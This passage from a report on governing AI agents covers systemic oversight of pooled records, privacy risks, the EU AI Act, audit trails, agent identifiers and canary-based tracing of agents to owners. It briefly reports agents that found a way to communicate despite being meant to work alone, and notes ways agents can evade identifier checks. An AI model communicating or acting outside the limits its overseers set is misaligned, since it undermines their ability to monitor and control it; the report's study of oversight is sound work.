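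*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that automated checks and limits can support human governance, and Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as one part of a larger system for managing risk. So the two sides differ mainly over what an organisation should rely on when its people are too busy or too slow to notice a problem.

Built-in limits have worked well in some fast systems, such as the automatic pause in E-mini trading in 2010, but they also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate even though OpenAI meant them to work alone. In the pump example, a spending cap would not have helped. A rule against selling stock that has not arrived would have broken the circle, but someone would first have had to realise that such circles could form.

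Having a person approve every order would not have helped either, because each order looked normal to the firm that placed it. An analyst who studied the pooled records for a few days could have found the circle and proposed the rule. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and it is probably the most promising way for people to oversee a large population of agents. It works only if somebody has pooled the records and the harm is small enough that a delay of a few days is acceptable.

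### Privacy, concentration of data and agents outside the scheme

If agents handle much of a person's business, their logs also record much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that governments or deployers could use such records for unjustified surveillance. Business customers often want little or no logging, and some deployers already offered them services that kept no logs, although Google's version stored logs for 72 hours. Identifiers are also risky because a leaked list of agents and their activities would help attackers choose whom to target.

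A single company may already be able to see the activity of many users' agents together. If Ash, Birch and Cedar all rented their agents from one deployer, that company could see all three orders and might spot the circle. It could also see much of the trade between its customers. The few companies that dominate cloud computing would be in a similar position if regulators asked them to monitor agents. Chan and colleagues suggest giving control of the data to representatives of the users, or releasing particular records only to someone who can show a compelling need.

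In some cases firms can share a conclusion without sharing the data behind it. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without revealing its balance. They also cite a 2025 trial in which 13 banks on the Swift payment network improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records.

The pool will also have gaps, because anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computer without a deployer. Some gaps matter less than one might expect, since an order disappears from the pool only if both the buyer and the seller are outside it. Suppose firms join independently of one another. The chance that the pool contains every order in a circle is then as follows:

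| Share of firms in the pool | Circle of 3 firms | Circle of 10 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 12 per cent |

In practice firms would not join independently, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to join. Banks and other services could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier, but an agent can avoid this by using the ordinary website as a person would. Strict requirements could also force people to use a few approved deployers, which would concentrate the data further. Chan and colleagues (2024) therefore consider requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, or reducing legal liability for people who adopt the measures voluntarily.

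### Law, standards and trials by October 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that orders pumps would probably not be high-risk.

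The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues think the oversight rules will fit agents badly even then, because companies design agents to work largely without people. They add that regulators who check on companies only periodically lack the tools to oversee agents and intervene in what they do. The Act also contains a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues (2025) see this duty as a possible basis for identifiers, although such a notice does not by itself tell people whose system it is.

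Financial regulators have gone further in pooling records. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, collects identifying information about large traders so it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. The Consolidated Audit Trail tracks orders across US share markets. Both depend on a regulator with authority over everyone who trades, and the open internet has no such regulator.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research and official specifications available by the end of August 2026. They found that two widely known protocols, Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for passing tasks between agents, help different systems work together but do not establish that one agent can safely delegate to another. Reid and colleagues say that the standards for digital credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted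 organisation issues these credentials to agents. They compare this with website security, which spread after the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it that it is no longer valid.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agent infrastructure as increasingly important but less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. The evidence that individual measures work comes mostly from experiments. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested a way to trace an agent to its owner without registering every agent beforehand. An investigator gets the agent to process a distinctive piece of content, called a canary, and the company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the account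 responsible.

Canaries made of unusual words worked almost perfectly on real agents whose owners were not trying to hide. A second kind, designed for owners who might filter or reword what their agents read, depends on meaning instead of exact wording. These canaries survived paraphrasing, and attempts to remove them also made the agents worse at their tasks. The method could help a scam victim find the account behind an agent, if the supplier has kept records and agrees to search them. It would not trace an agent whose model runs entirely on its owner's computer.
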